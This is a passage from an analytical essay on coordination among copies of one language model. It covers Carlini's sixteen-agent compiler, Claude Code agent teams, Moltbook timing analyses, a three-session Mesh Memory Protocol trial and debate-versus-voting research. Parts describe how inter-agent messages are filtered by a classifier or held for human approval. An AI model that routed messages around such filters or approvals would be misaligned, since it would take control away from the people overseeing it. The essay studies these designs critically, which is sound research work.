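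The agents would have kept working if Carlini had left for a night, but it is less clear that they would have made progress. When they began to compile the Linux kernel, all of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with Claude's compiler. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. Carlini redirected all sixteen agents without sending them a message, by changing what they could find to work on. Carlini also gave some agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

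The repair for the collision kept sixteen copies of one model and changed only how the work was divided. This fits Carlini's explanation that the kernel was one giant task, and is evidence against the interpretation in *The Ensemble Age* that the copies lacked diversity and so got stuck on the same problem in the same way. Different models might have tried different fixes, but a bug that blocks the whole kernel would have blocked them too.

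Claude Code's agent teams combine features of both arrangements. The lead starts the teammates, creates the tasks and cannot hand over its role. But teammates can claim free tasks themselves and write to each other by name, and each has its own context window, which does not include the lead's conversation. In auto mode, a classifier reads every message before delivery and can block it, so messages pass through a central filter before the receiver judges them. The software also labels each message as coming from another session, not the user, so a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf. Restarting the lead leaves the task list on disk but does not restore teammates that ran inside the lead's process, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

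A simpler option is a subagent, a helper with its own context window that reports its result to the session that started it. While the team feature is on, a subagent launches as a teammate if Claude gives it a name, so a team can form without anyone asking for one.

In August 2026, Anthropic also made it possible for sessions that a person had started separately to message each other, whether or not they were asked to. The receiving session's controls deliver, hold or refuse each message, and a held message waits until the person approves it or a setting changes (Anthropic, 2026). Swapping the memories of two such sessions would not change which messages get through, because that depends on the settings. The sessions may also have nothing in common but their owner, so they can route messages without a person and still have no joint task.

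The table compares these cases with a person who pastes messages without reading them, independent runs whose most common answer is chosen, and the two arrangements Xu named. The entries are based on each system's design, not on test results, so "yes" under content means only that replacing the messages should make a difference.

| Case | Who routes | Who decides acceptance | Does content matter? | Where memory resides | Who sets goals and vetoes | Nearest to |
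|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who reads and selects | the manager | the manager | yes | separate windows | the manager | orchestrated parallelism |
| Person who pastes unread | the person, only as carrier | each session | yes | separate windows | the person | peers with a slow connection |
| Model leading subagents | the leading session | mostly the leading session | yes | mostly the leader's window | a person, then the leader | orchestrated parallelism |
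| Claude Code agent team | lead and teammates | each teammate, in auto mode after a filter | yes | separate windows and a shared task list | a person, then the lead | between the two |
| Separate sessions with messaging | the sessions or their owner | settings or the owner, then the session | yes | each session | the owner, for each session | peers, perhaps without a joint task |
| Sixteen Claudes and a compiler | each agent picks from shared files | the merging agent, git and the tests | yes, through code | shared files | the researcher | neither |
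| Independent runs with a vote | a program | a counting rule | no messages | nothing shared | a person | orchestrated parallelism without exchange |
| Three sessions on the Mesh Memory Protocol | the sessions | each session | yes | each session's own store | the founder | protocol-mediated collective intelligence |

Xu's wording is hardest to apply when a person pastes text between sessions without reading it. The person routes everything, as in orchestrated parallelism, but each session interprets the text independently, and a script could do the person's job. The compiler is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Its agents worked without an orchestrator and shared a few strict rules, as in protocol-mediated collective intelligence, but they influenced each other through the code they left behind, and no agent had its own memory to protect.

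### What activity records can reveal

Outsiders can seldom remove the person or swap two memories, and often have only a log of who posted what and when. One large attempt to detect human direction from such a log examined Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Security researchers then discovered that the 1.5 million agents it claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that people could post as any agent. The agents ran on more than one model, so the case is about detecting human direction in general, not specifically among copies of one model.

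Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, starts from the software that most of the agents used, OpenClaw. It wakes an agent on a schedule, the "heartbeat", which Li puts at every four hours or more. The agent looks at the forum, decides whether to write something and goes dormant again. A person can prompt it at any time in between. Li therefore expects regular posting from agents left to themselves and irregular posting from agents that people prompt, and measures regularity with the coefficient of variation:

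CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 12 minutes and 15.5 hours has the same mean gap but a CoV above 1.6. Li classifies accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over two weeks, but only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for classification. Of these, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

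The thresholds are hard to justify even for an agent that nobody prompts. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. Its CoV is then √(1 − *p*), which falls below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is 0.5, its CoV is 0.71 and it counts as ambiguous. If the agent instead reacts to events arriving at random, the gaps between its posts follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Its CoV is therefore about 1, which puts it on the border of the human-influenced class even though no human is involved.

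Li's figures also fit poorly with a four-hour cycle. The accounts classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent on that cycle wakes only six times. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a heartbeat of 30 minutes. It also reports that Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in 40 days, so both intervals may be correct for different dates.

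Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to check the method against. Promotional language and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts showed no significant association with posting regularity. The main support for the method is a natural experiment that occurred when Moltbook went offline after a security breach and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand on its return. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall (which differs from the 54.8 per cent above). Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

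Elsewhere in the same paper, Li attributes the rise in the autonomous share to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did. This contradicts the paper's other account of who returned first. Both kinds of agent also needed an owner to reconnect them, so a quick return is a sign that the owner was attentive, not that the owner dictated the posts.

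The outage alone may have produced the result. Li describes excluding gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the outage, which the paper says lasted 44 hours. An account that posted exactly every four hours except during the outage would have a CoV above 1 no matter how long it posted within the two weeks. With 20 regular gaps and the 44-hour gap, for instance, its CoV would be 1.44. Accounts that returned after the outage would therefore look human-influenced, while new accounts would not. The 47.9 per cent figure comes from a three-day window after the restart, which excludes the long gap. If Li made no correction, the outage would explain both findings without any difference in who wrote the posts.

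Even the length of the outage is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods, on 31 January and 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart, but Li's introduction dates the start to 1 February, which would shorten the outage to about 44 hours. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes a Moltbook post dated 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. If those dates are right, the site was working for part of the time it was supposedly offline. Li finished the study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

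Another result counts directly against inferring human direction from irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their 40 days, and found that 99 were irregular, with a CoV well above 0.7. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and more than a quarter of all gaps were under one second. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person typing. The accounts were irregular because they worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, as programs that process tasks in batches do. The comparison with Li is imperfect. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, which Li left out because agents often write them in reaction to others, and they chose the most active accounts, which may not resemble the rest. The finding still shows that automated accounts can be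 highly irregular.

Lewis accepts that a steady rhythm can establish automation but argues that irregularity "is not proof of human authorship". An agent may wake outside its schedule because another user mentions it or another program signals it. It may wait and retry after reaching a usage limit. Its owner may close the laptop, or it may look at the forum and decide not to post. One of Lewis's examples, an agent called eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the one before. Two comments of more than 700 characters each arrived less than a millisecond apart.

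Such timing rules out a person typing the comments into the site, but not a person deciding what they should be about. According to Lewis, eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust between agents, and its regular job was to build a security tool of that kind for its owner. Li describes four accounts that produced about a third of all comments in the first part of the study. When they commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes them to one human operator with a script, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Timestamps are evidence about who submits a message, but Li's two classes combine that question with who set the goal.

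The content of the posts provides some evidence of whether messages influenced their readers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and that 64.6 per cent of the comments they analysed had no argumentative connection to the post. Comments also shared little vocabulary with the posts (3.2 per cent in one passage of the paper, 0.69 per cent in another). The vocabulary measure exaggerates how unrelated the comments were, because a ten-word comment on a post with a hundred different words could score at most 10 per cent. Still, many of these comments would probably have been similar under a different post.

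Lewis gives a counterexample in which an agent called AI-Noon explained the *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check sayings attributed to the Prophet, and eudaemon_0 took up AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours. The word *isnād* then appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents, often as a model for checking where software came from. Of these, 3,175 named neither agent, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon. The idea clearly spread through messages, but anyone who tried to trace it from the text would usually have found no source or the wrong one.

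Moltbook's changes to its instruction files came closer to a real intervention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed the agents' behaviour at once. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist that agents fetched at each heartbeat. A redesign of that checklist after 1 March halved the number of daily posts. The site's operators could direct thousands of agents without prompting any individually or carrying messages between them. An agent that followed the checklist punctually would still have counted as autonomous by Li's measure.

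## What happened when three Claude sessions ran on the protocol

Researchers who studied Moltbook could read the agents' posts but not their owners' instructions. Xu, who reports the most detailed trial of the Mesh Memory Protocol, knew the full set-up. But the April paper prints no messages from the task it describes at length. Its two captured messages come from other work on the same network, so readers have to rely on Xu's summary of what the sessions did.

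### A sprint in fourteen waves

The task was to produce narratives for use as training data, in 14 batches that Xu calls waves. Three sessions of Claude Opus 4.7 shared the work, on a Mac and a Windows computer on the same local network. The execution session generated the narratives. The quality-review session scored each batch against a rubric while the execution session produced the next, to catch faults before the collection was final. The compliance session checked pass rates and decisions about method against rules registered in advance to prevent anyone from quietly changing the method after seeing some results.

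The sessions had the same model weights, but each had its own role prompt and its own field weights for judging messages. The prompts and field weights varied together, so the sprint cannot show which of them caused a session to behave differently.

Xu, the only human involved, held the founder's veto from outside the mesh and, by the paper's account, did not route work between the sessions. The plugin announced each incoming message with a short notice containing a snippet of the message's focus field. If the plugin found one of four keywords (HALT, DIRECTIVE, RESULT or ACK), it tagged the notice with that word. The session could then fetch the full message.

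### A dispute over method

Between the fourth and fifth waves, the sessions disagreed about a hyperparameter sweep, which involves training a model several times with different settings and keeping the ones that perform best on held-out data. The registered rules prescribed one validation scheme, or way of comparing the settings.

The execution session proposed a different scheme, and the quality-review session accepted it as standard practice. The compliance session then used what Xu calls its "halt authority" and cited the commitment in the registered rules. The quality-review session reread the rules and withdrew its acceptance. The execution session agreed to the original scheme, which settled the dispute without a human, and rebuilt the work while narrative generation continued in the background.

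Xu presents this as an example of lineage, because the sessions traced a contested claim back to an authoritative source. A simpler explanation is that one session had the right to stop the others and all three could read the same rulebook. "Halt authority" sounds like a power assigned beforehand. The plugin also looks for the word HALT, and a reply form from an unrelated audit has an entry for the state of halt authority, which suggests that halting was an established procedure at the company. Three sessions with the same prompts, the same document and an ordinary message channel might well have taken the same steps.

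It is also unclear what lineage contributed. Lineage connects messages to earlier messages, but a document settled the matter. A halt message that named the document and the relevant clause would have been enough to send the reviewer there. The sessions may not even have used structured messages for the exchange. The documentation for SYM.BOT's *sym-mesh-channel*, the plugin that connects Claude Code sessions to the mesh, lists one command for free text and another for seven-field observations, and mentions the admission test only for the second.

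The role prompts would show whether the compliance session's authority came from its instructions. A log of what the quality-review session opened between the halt and its reversal would show whether it traced message keys back through the lineage or just opened a file.

The episode shows that copies of one model can disagree and that one can correct another. The execution and review sessions had agreed on a scheme that broke the rules, perhaps because their shared training gave them the same idea of standard practice. The compliance session objected because its job was to compare decisions with the rules. This is a reason to give one session a separate checking role, although a single session told to consult the rules before every change of method might also have caught the problem.

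Xu does not report whether the rejected scheme would have given worse results. The sessions enforced a commitment, which has value in itself, but the right answer was in the rulebook from the start. The dispute therefore falls short of the aim of Xu's June paper, for a group to derive a conclusion that no member holds alone.

### Two sessions restart

Partway through the sprint, the compliance and quality-review sessions restarted with empty context windows while the execution session kept generating. Both rejoined the work without reloading their old conversations. According to Xu, each got its role from its configuration and its knowledge of the work from its own stored messages, plus a short broadcast about the current state of the task. Xu says this worked because the protocol filters messages before storing them, which made recall fast and relevant, but reports no recall times and no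 count of what the sessions forgot or got wrong afterwards.

Ordinary saved notes and a summary from a colleague could explain the same result. SYM.BOT instructs Claude Code sessions to search the mesh's memory whenever they start, with queries such as "what was I working on". A session with a plain text file and an instruction to read it would do something very similar. The agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler restarted from shared notes in this way, with no admission test. The memory in Xu's sprint may not have been filtered as described, because the plugin also kept the full text of incoming messages.

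The sprint is a poor test of whether each session had its own memory, because the restarted sessions could draw on the broadcast briefing as well as their own stores. Xu reports an episode from a different job that tests this better. Both Windows sessions restarted, and the Mac session broadcast a short message that described the task but not what either of them had been doing. Both Windows sessions acknowledged it, found their own earlier messages in their local stores and resumed where they had stopped. This is reasonable evidence that the stores work, but sessions with private notes files would pass the same test.

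A person may also have contributed. According to SYM.BOT's later instructions, Claude Code needs a special setting, confirmed at the start of each session, before messages can reach a session while it is working. If this was already true in April, someone had to confirm the setting at each restart and could have typed an opening prompt.

To tell which facts came from a session's own memory and which came from the briefing, one would need a record of everything that entered the two context windows between the restart and each session's first useful contribution, including any such prompt. Even with that record, only a controlled comparison could show that filtered memory works better than plain notes.

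### A form that another session filled in

The third observation comes from the company's daily operations, not from the sprint. A session acting as chief marketing officer drafted a form for audit replies and broadcast it. The form's entries included the verdict, two specific checks, remaining concerns and the state of halt authority. Two reviews then used these entries word for word, but one came from the marketing session itself, so only the session acting as chief operating officer adopted a format that another had written.

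Xu takes the episode as proof that agents make real use of the optional message body. Neither the protocol nor the role prompts had defined this form, so the marketing session devised it during the task. But a language model that receives a form will usually fill it in, especially if asked to. The sessions that wrote and received this form were also copies of one model, with the same habits of naming and layout.

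The text of the broadcast would show whether it asked for replies in this format, and the role prompts would show whether sessions had a general instruction to comply with such requests. The raw messages would also show where the form appeared, since the published specification has no message body. Xu leaves open whether the form coordinated the audit better than free-text replies would have.

### What the output figures measure

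The execution session generated 3,833 narratives, of which 2,998 (78.2 per cent) passed automated checks. Output came within 5 per cent of the registered targets. Xu reports that five waves after a fix (5, 6b, 8, RC and RC-2) had an average pass rate of 98.5 per cent, and takes this as evidence that the mesh's cycle of halting, diagnosing and fixing had found robust settings.

These figures have no baseline, because nobody produced narratives under the same rules without the protocol. One session working alone might have kept more narratives or fewer. The share kept also does not measure quality, because stricter checks would lower it and might leave a better collection. The collection is under embargo, so outsiders cannot judge the narratives.

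The 98.5 per cent figure has the further problem that it covers only selected waves. Xu does not explain why these five count and other late waves, such as the seventh, do not. If all 14 waves were the same size and the pass rate measures the same thing as the share kept, the other nine waves averaged only about 67 per cent:

(14 × 78.2 − 5 × 98.5) ÷ 9 ≈ 66.9

Both assumptions may be wrong, but the calculation shows how much the choice of waves can matter. Xu offers the statistics for each wave and the registered rules on request. The rules would show whether the five waves had been specified in advance.

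Even if failures fell after a fix, that would not be evidence for the protocol, because any team that repairs a fault should see fewer failures, whether the instruction to repair it came from a peer, an orchestrator or a person. One fault Xu mentions, a contamination of the data format, came from tools used before the sessions' own work, and repairing a fault of that kind would raise the pass rate under any arrangement.

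### Xu's concessions and reply

Xu's paper calls the deployment an existence proof, meaning it shows that the protocol can run, and limits that claim to three sessions of one model on one local network. The deployment had no comparison group, and Xu concedes that a controlled comparison with other frameworks "would strengthen every claim in this paper".

The sprint also produced no clean case of a session accepting one field of a message while contesting another. Xu does not count the data-format fault as one because the protocol's admission decision did not catch it. The paper's only example is a message captured outside the sprint, whose recorded values are hard to reconcile with Xu's description. The sprint therefore did not test field-by-field admission, the feature that most clearly separates the protocol from an ordinary message channel.

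Xu's largest concession is that a bounded task with three agents does not need the protocol. Xu argues that the protocol is still valuable because its memory survives restarts, it can support work whose full history is too long for any context window, and its admission rule stays the same for a session that joins late. Xu adds that the surveyed alternatives, including Claude Code's agent teams, lack both the lineage used to settle the dispute and the filtered memory used in the restarts.

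This reply is about durability rather than better decisions, and the restarts give it some support. It is hard to tell how much, because Xu does not report how many days or tokens the sprint took, or why the two sessions restarted. The 3,833 narratives may not all have fit in one context window, but the sessions could leave them in files and exchange only scores and decisions.

The reply also compares the protocol with a weak competitor, a session that relies on its running conversation. A session that saves notes to disk can also survive restarts and long histories, as can the single orchestrator with a database that Xu considers as an objection. Xu's survey of alternatives compares their designs, but nobody ran any of them on the sprint. If filtered memory has an advantage over notes, it should appear when the notes grow so long or contradictory that a restarted session picks the wrong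 ones.

### Later deployments and outside evidence

A limited search of the web and research papers up to December 2026 found no independent replication or published criticism of the deployment. The software is open source, so others could run it. The only other implementation SYM.BOT lists is its own Claude Code plugin.

SYM.BOT has published further examples, including one it presents as its main proof. In that example, a development session found a crash, wrote a fix and asked a session on another machine for clearance. The second session read the changed code, searched every place that used the affected cache and checked that the fix could not leave parts of the program waiting for each other forever. It then gave clearance, and the first session released the fix. SYM.BOT shows the terminal windows of both sessions, so this example is better documented than the sprint in the April paper.

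The two sessions evidently exchanged a request and a useful review without a person relaying messages. But the reviewer again had a special role, as chief technology officer, and the exchange was not compared with one in which a helper session reviews code for its leader. By August 2026, SYM.BOT's list of the software's limits included "Human approval remains human for consequential actions". Releasing a production fix seems to be such an action.

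In another example, the log does not support the claim. SYM.BOT describes a programming assistant, a music app and an exercise app that together recognise a user's fatigue, which none of them could have identified alone. In what it calls the production log from that session, the programming assistant reports a "cautiously optimistic" mood at ten in the morning and the music app plays an indie rock song. The log mentions neither the exercise app nor fatigue. It shows one program reacting to one message from another, not three programs combining partial information.

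SYM.BOT also reports a test of the protocol on 24 April 2026 with three peers on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The peers ran on the company's *xmesh-agent*, a program whose agents wake when a message arrives. The test consisted of three model calls and three messages and cost $0.00023. It confirms that the software works with a model other than Claude, but an average of one call per peer left little opportunity for a dispute like the one in the sprint. All three peers used the same model, so the test did not cover the mixed groups that Xu lists as open work.

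Xu's two papers from June 2026 add theory and synthetic experiments. In the main experiment of *Mesh Inference*, Xu gave 20 simulated agents partial measurements of the same six unknown numbers. No agent could work out all six alone, just as knowing only the sum of two numbers doesn't reveal either one. By exchanging estimates, the agents reached an average error of 0.041, the same as a central program that had all the measurements, while isolated agents had an error of 0.805. However, the agents were linear equations, and Xu states that the result does not extend to language models.

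The same paper exposes a weakness in the April protocol. Xu simulated a chain of three agents in which only the first had a piece of information that only the last needed. When the middle agent learned it but did not pass it on, the last agent recovered nothing. The April rule against remixing without a new observation would forbid the middle agent from forwarding the information. Xu proposes allowing forwarding when the original source is new to the receiver. The sprint could not have revealed the problem if all three sessions received every broadcast directly.

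The other June paper, *On the Necessity of a Liquid Substrate for Mesh Intelligence* (Xu, 2026), proves that a network with fixed weights cannot optimally track a changing quantity from irregularly timed observations unless its estimate accounts for the time between them. Xu also applies this result to language models, but notes that they can take the elapsed time as an input. A timestamp in each message might therefore be enough for sessions like those in the sprint.

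Other researchers have tested memory admission with different systems. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) compares a method that judges which memories to admit with a filter applied at retrieval, the same contrast Xu uses to argue for early filtering. The admission method did significantly better on questions of objective fact. It had no significant advantage in keeping memories within their proper scope or in handling conflicts between memory and evidence, so whether admission helps may depend on the task.

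*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) measures how often a group's admission check stops false claims. In three sets of 100 trials, a language model acting as judge rejected none of the false claims in one set, 1 per cent in another and 68 per cent in the third. Xu gives no such rate for the sprint, so nobody can tell how many false messages the three sessions received or how many they let in.

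## What it means for instances to converge

When all three hospital sessions report an average wait of 47 days, their messages may have caused the agreement, or each session may have found the figure independently. The messages may also have made the answers more or less accurate. Running the same sessions without messages shows how much of the agreement the messages caused, and checking both sets of answers against the records shows whether the messages improved accuracy.

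In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) made both comparisons with seven models from seven providers. The models judged whether programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and excerpts of their reasoning. One round raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. About two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts had drawn dissent before the exchange, but after three rounds every wrong verdict was unanimous.

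Most of this increase in agreement did not depend on contact between the judges. When Shu asked them to reconsider without seeing one another's verdicts, unanimity rose 79.6 per cent as much as in the full debate. The figure was 91.5 per cent when they saw the others' verdicts without the reasoning, and 69 per cent when they saw random verdicts. The full debate raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than the verdicts alone.

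These figures come from the easier cases. Shu had to drop any program for which a judge gave an unreadable answer, which left 291 of 600, and the dropped programs were much more often disputed. The judges were also different models. Copies of one model have a further reason to agree, since they start with the same tendencies.

### Agreement without messages

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make the same choice when they cannot communicate. It reuses 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions have no right answer. One offers a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening.

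Each question came with one of three instructions. Under "pick", the model chose an option and earned the points shown on it. Under "guess", it predicted an unseen partner's choice. Under "coordinate", both partners earned points only if they chose the same option. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options.

The measure of agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the group are the same:

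coordination index = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers and *m*ⱼ the number that chose option *j*. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a score that averages 1 for random choices and reaches 5 for perfect agreement on a question with five options. The average scores with the plain instructions were as follows:

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
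|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick" rows matter most here because nobody had a reason to match anyone else. People's choices were close to random, while the models agreed about twice as often as chance. On a question with five options, the models' score of 2.21 means that two answers match 44 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the people's score of 1.20. Asking for coordination raised the people's Nottingham score by almost 1 point but the Llama models' score by only 0.29, so most of the models' agreement was already present without the request.

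One question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people had to match a partner, most chose money, and their score rose from 1.46 to 4.33. The models scored 2.8 when they simply picked and 2.71 when they tried to coordinate. More reasoning did not clearly help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. This habit produces mismatches when prompts list the options in different orders, but it would lead sessions that start from the same text to agree.

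The study did not test identical copies in isolation. The Llama column combines three related models and the Qwen column two. Aharon and colleagues found that restricting a group to one family raised agreement by making its answers less varied, so copies of a single model would probably agree more often still. (They also write that people remained ahead of the families on the Nottingham "guess" and "coordinate" questions, although in their own averages the Llama models are slightly ahead on both.)

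Silent agreement like this is useful when any shared choice will do, such as which date format to use in a report. It is a problem for anyone who counts agreement as evidence. If three sessions would each have measured waiting times from the date of referral without communicating, their agreement on that rule after a long exchange is not evidence that the exchange helped or that the rule is right.

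### How an exchange can mislead

Messages can also produce agreement on a worse answer, even when every session is honest and calculates correctly. Suppose that session A measures a quantity as 10 and session B measures it as 16, and that the two measurements are equally reliable. The best estimate from both is their average, 13. A sends its 10 to B, which works out the average and sends back 13. If A takes this for an independent measurement, it averages again:

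½ × 10 + ½ × 13 = 11.5 = ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 16

A has unintentionally given its own measurement three-quarters of the weight. If the errors of the two measurements are independent and typically the same size, the expected squared error of this estimate is 25 per cent larger than that of the plain average. A could be more careful and give B's figure double weight because it rests on two measurements. It would then get 12, which is still too close to its own measurement, because it would have counted two measurements as three. If B now accepts A's new figure, the two sessions agree completely, but on a worse estimate than the 13 that B already had.

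Lineage would expose the mistake, because B's message would list A's message as its parent, but it would not determine how A should handle the echo. If A drops the message, as Xu recommends for echoes, it stays at 10 and loses B's measurement. To use the message correctly, A needs B's method of calculating 13. It can then adopt that figure or work back to B's measurement (2 × 13 − 10 = 16). B would avoid the problem by sending 16 in the first place.

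Errors from shared training are harder to deal with. Suppose the true value is 8 and something in the model's training adds 5 to every copy's reading. A's own error of −3 and B's of +3 cancel in the average, but the shared error remains, so the result is 13. Adding a thousand more copies would not bring the average closer to 8. Lineage could not reveal the shared error either, because the error is in the weights and no message carried it.

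According to *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), agents that share training data or architecture can form echo chambers, in which the majority view dominates even when it is wrong. Another copy acting as judge may not help, because a judging model has blind spots similar to those of the agents it judges (*Minority Sentinel*, 2026). A session can find such an error only with evidence from outside the model, such as the hospital's records or the result of running a program.

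### Debate and the right answer

Researchers first proposed debates between copies to fix a weakness in single models. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that a model repeatedly reviewing its own answers produced no new ideas once it was confident of an answer, even if that answer was wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought". To counter it, they had two instances argue opposite sides and a third act as judge. On 200 arithmetic questions whose obvious answers are wrong, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26 per cent alone, 27.5 per cent when it reviewed its own work, 29.5 per cent with a majority vote over several answers and 37 per cent with debate.

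Later studies usually used a simpler form of debate, in which several instances answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and then a vote decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that this kind of debate does not raise the expected belief in the right answer. They model that belief as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

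In their model, an agent's belief consists of a number for each possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every agent it saw giving that answer. Suppose that five copies each start with 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answer correctly and two do not. The expected belief after the round is then

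(6 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.6

which is the same as before. If four happen to be right, the belief rises to 0.67, and if only two are, it falls to 0.53, but these movements balance out over many debates.

Voting, by contrast, does improve on the single copy. With these numbers, a majority of the five first answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time. One round of debate before the vote lowers this to 67.5 per cent, because the copies have all seen the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistake. Choi and colleagues also prove that the accuracy of a vote without debate approaches 100 per cent as the number of copies grows, provided the right answer is each copy's most probable one. If a shared error makes a wrong answer the most probable one instead, adding copies makes the vote more likely to choose it.

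The theorem assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, which holds when copies start out alike and all see one another's answers. It also assumes that agents only count answers, so they cannot find a flaw in an argument, and a sound proof affects them no more than a guess does. They repeat the mistake A made with the 13 by counting every round's answers as new evidence, although the later ones partly derive from the earlier ones.

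The experiments partly support the theory. Choi and colleagues had five instances of one model answer questions from seven benchmarks, with two, three or five rounds of debate, and varied which instances saw each other's responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, one instance averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8 and a vote without debate 76.9. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. The average accuracy of individual instances also stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

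The Qwen model's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic. On that benchmark, voting scored 99 per cent, a single instance 81, and the debate arrangement that performed best overall 76. Without arithmetic, voting averages 73.2 per cent and debate 73.4. Debate used more computation for this result, so it was still less efficient, but the evidence that it is less accurate than voting is weaker than the overall averages suggest. Debate's arithmetic score is also hard to explain as neutral drift, because it is lower than a single instance's.

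Choi and colleagues then changed the debate so that agents kept the right answer once they gave it. Average accuracy rose above 82 per cent, but this change requires knowing the right answer beforehand. When agents instead kept or copied the majority's answer, debate was more accurate than in its original form but still less accurate than a vote without debate.

### Replies to the martingale argument

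The later replies mostly accept the theorem but drop one of its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority vote. The two results are compatible because they rest on different premises. Hu and colleagues assume, for example, that at least one agent starts with a correct answer.

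In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate more answers than they need and start the debate from a varied selection, so that the selection is more likely to include the right answer. They also train agents to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take the others' confidence into account. If agents are more confident when they are right, right answers gain influence and the expected belief in them rises. Both methods beat ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) produces a similar rise in expected belief by training each agent's private critique of the debate.

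Selecting a set of different answers, however, discards how often each answer occurred, which a vote relies on. The benefit of confidence ratings and better critiques comes from extra training, so copies of an ordinary model that only exchange structured messages would not necessarily have it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption about counting most directly, in *When Debate Helps*. They point out that debate can beat a vote when a minority has the right answer and the others can recognise it, as long as debate does not overturn too many answers that the vote had right. To test whether agents can recognise a right answer, they gave them another agent's reasoning with every statement of the answer removed. With both models and on both benchmarks they tried, correct reasoning moved the agents towards the right answer more than equally long wrong reasoning did, so the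 agents were doing more than counting answers.

This ability varies between models. Under the same procedure, Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing from debate, as the martingale argument predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved on the vote. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the final judging step instead of the exchange. Judging the first answers gave an average accuracy of 76.5 per cent, and judging the answers given after three rounds gave 78.5. About two points therefore came from the exchange, although many of the agents were copies with small random changes to their weights. On one mathematics benchmark, groups of another model, OLMo-3-7B, ended below the vote even though correct minority answers were available.

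Debate can improve agents' individual answers without outperforming a vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debates between three agents with votes over nine independent answers, so that both methods generated the same number of answers. Agents in the debates corrected more errors than they introduced, mostly in the first exchange, but across 23 small models debate averaged 84.4 per cent and voting 84.8. Groups of copies of one model overturned 42.9 per cent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 63.7 per cent for groups of different models.

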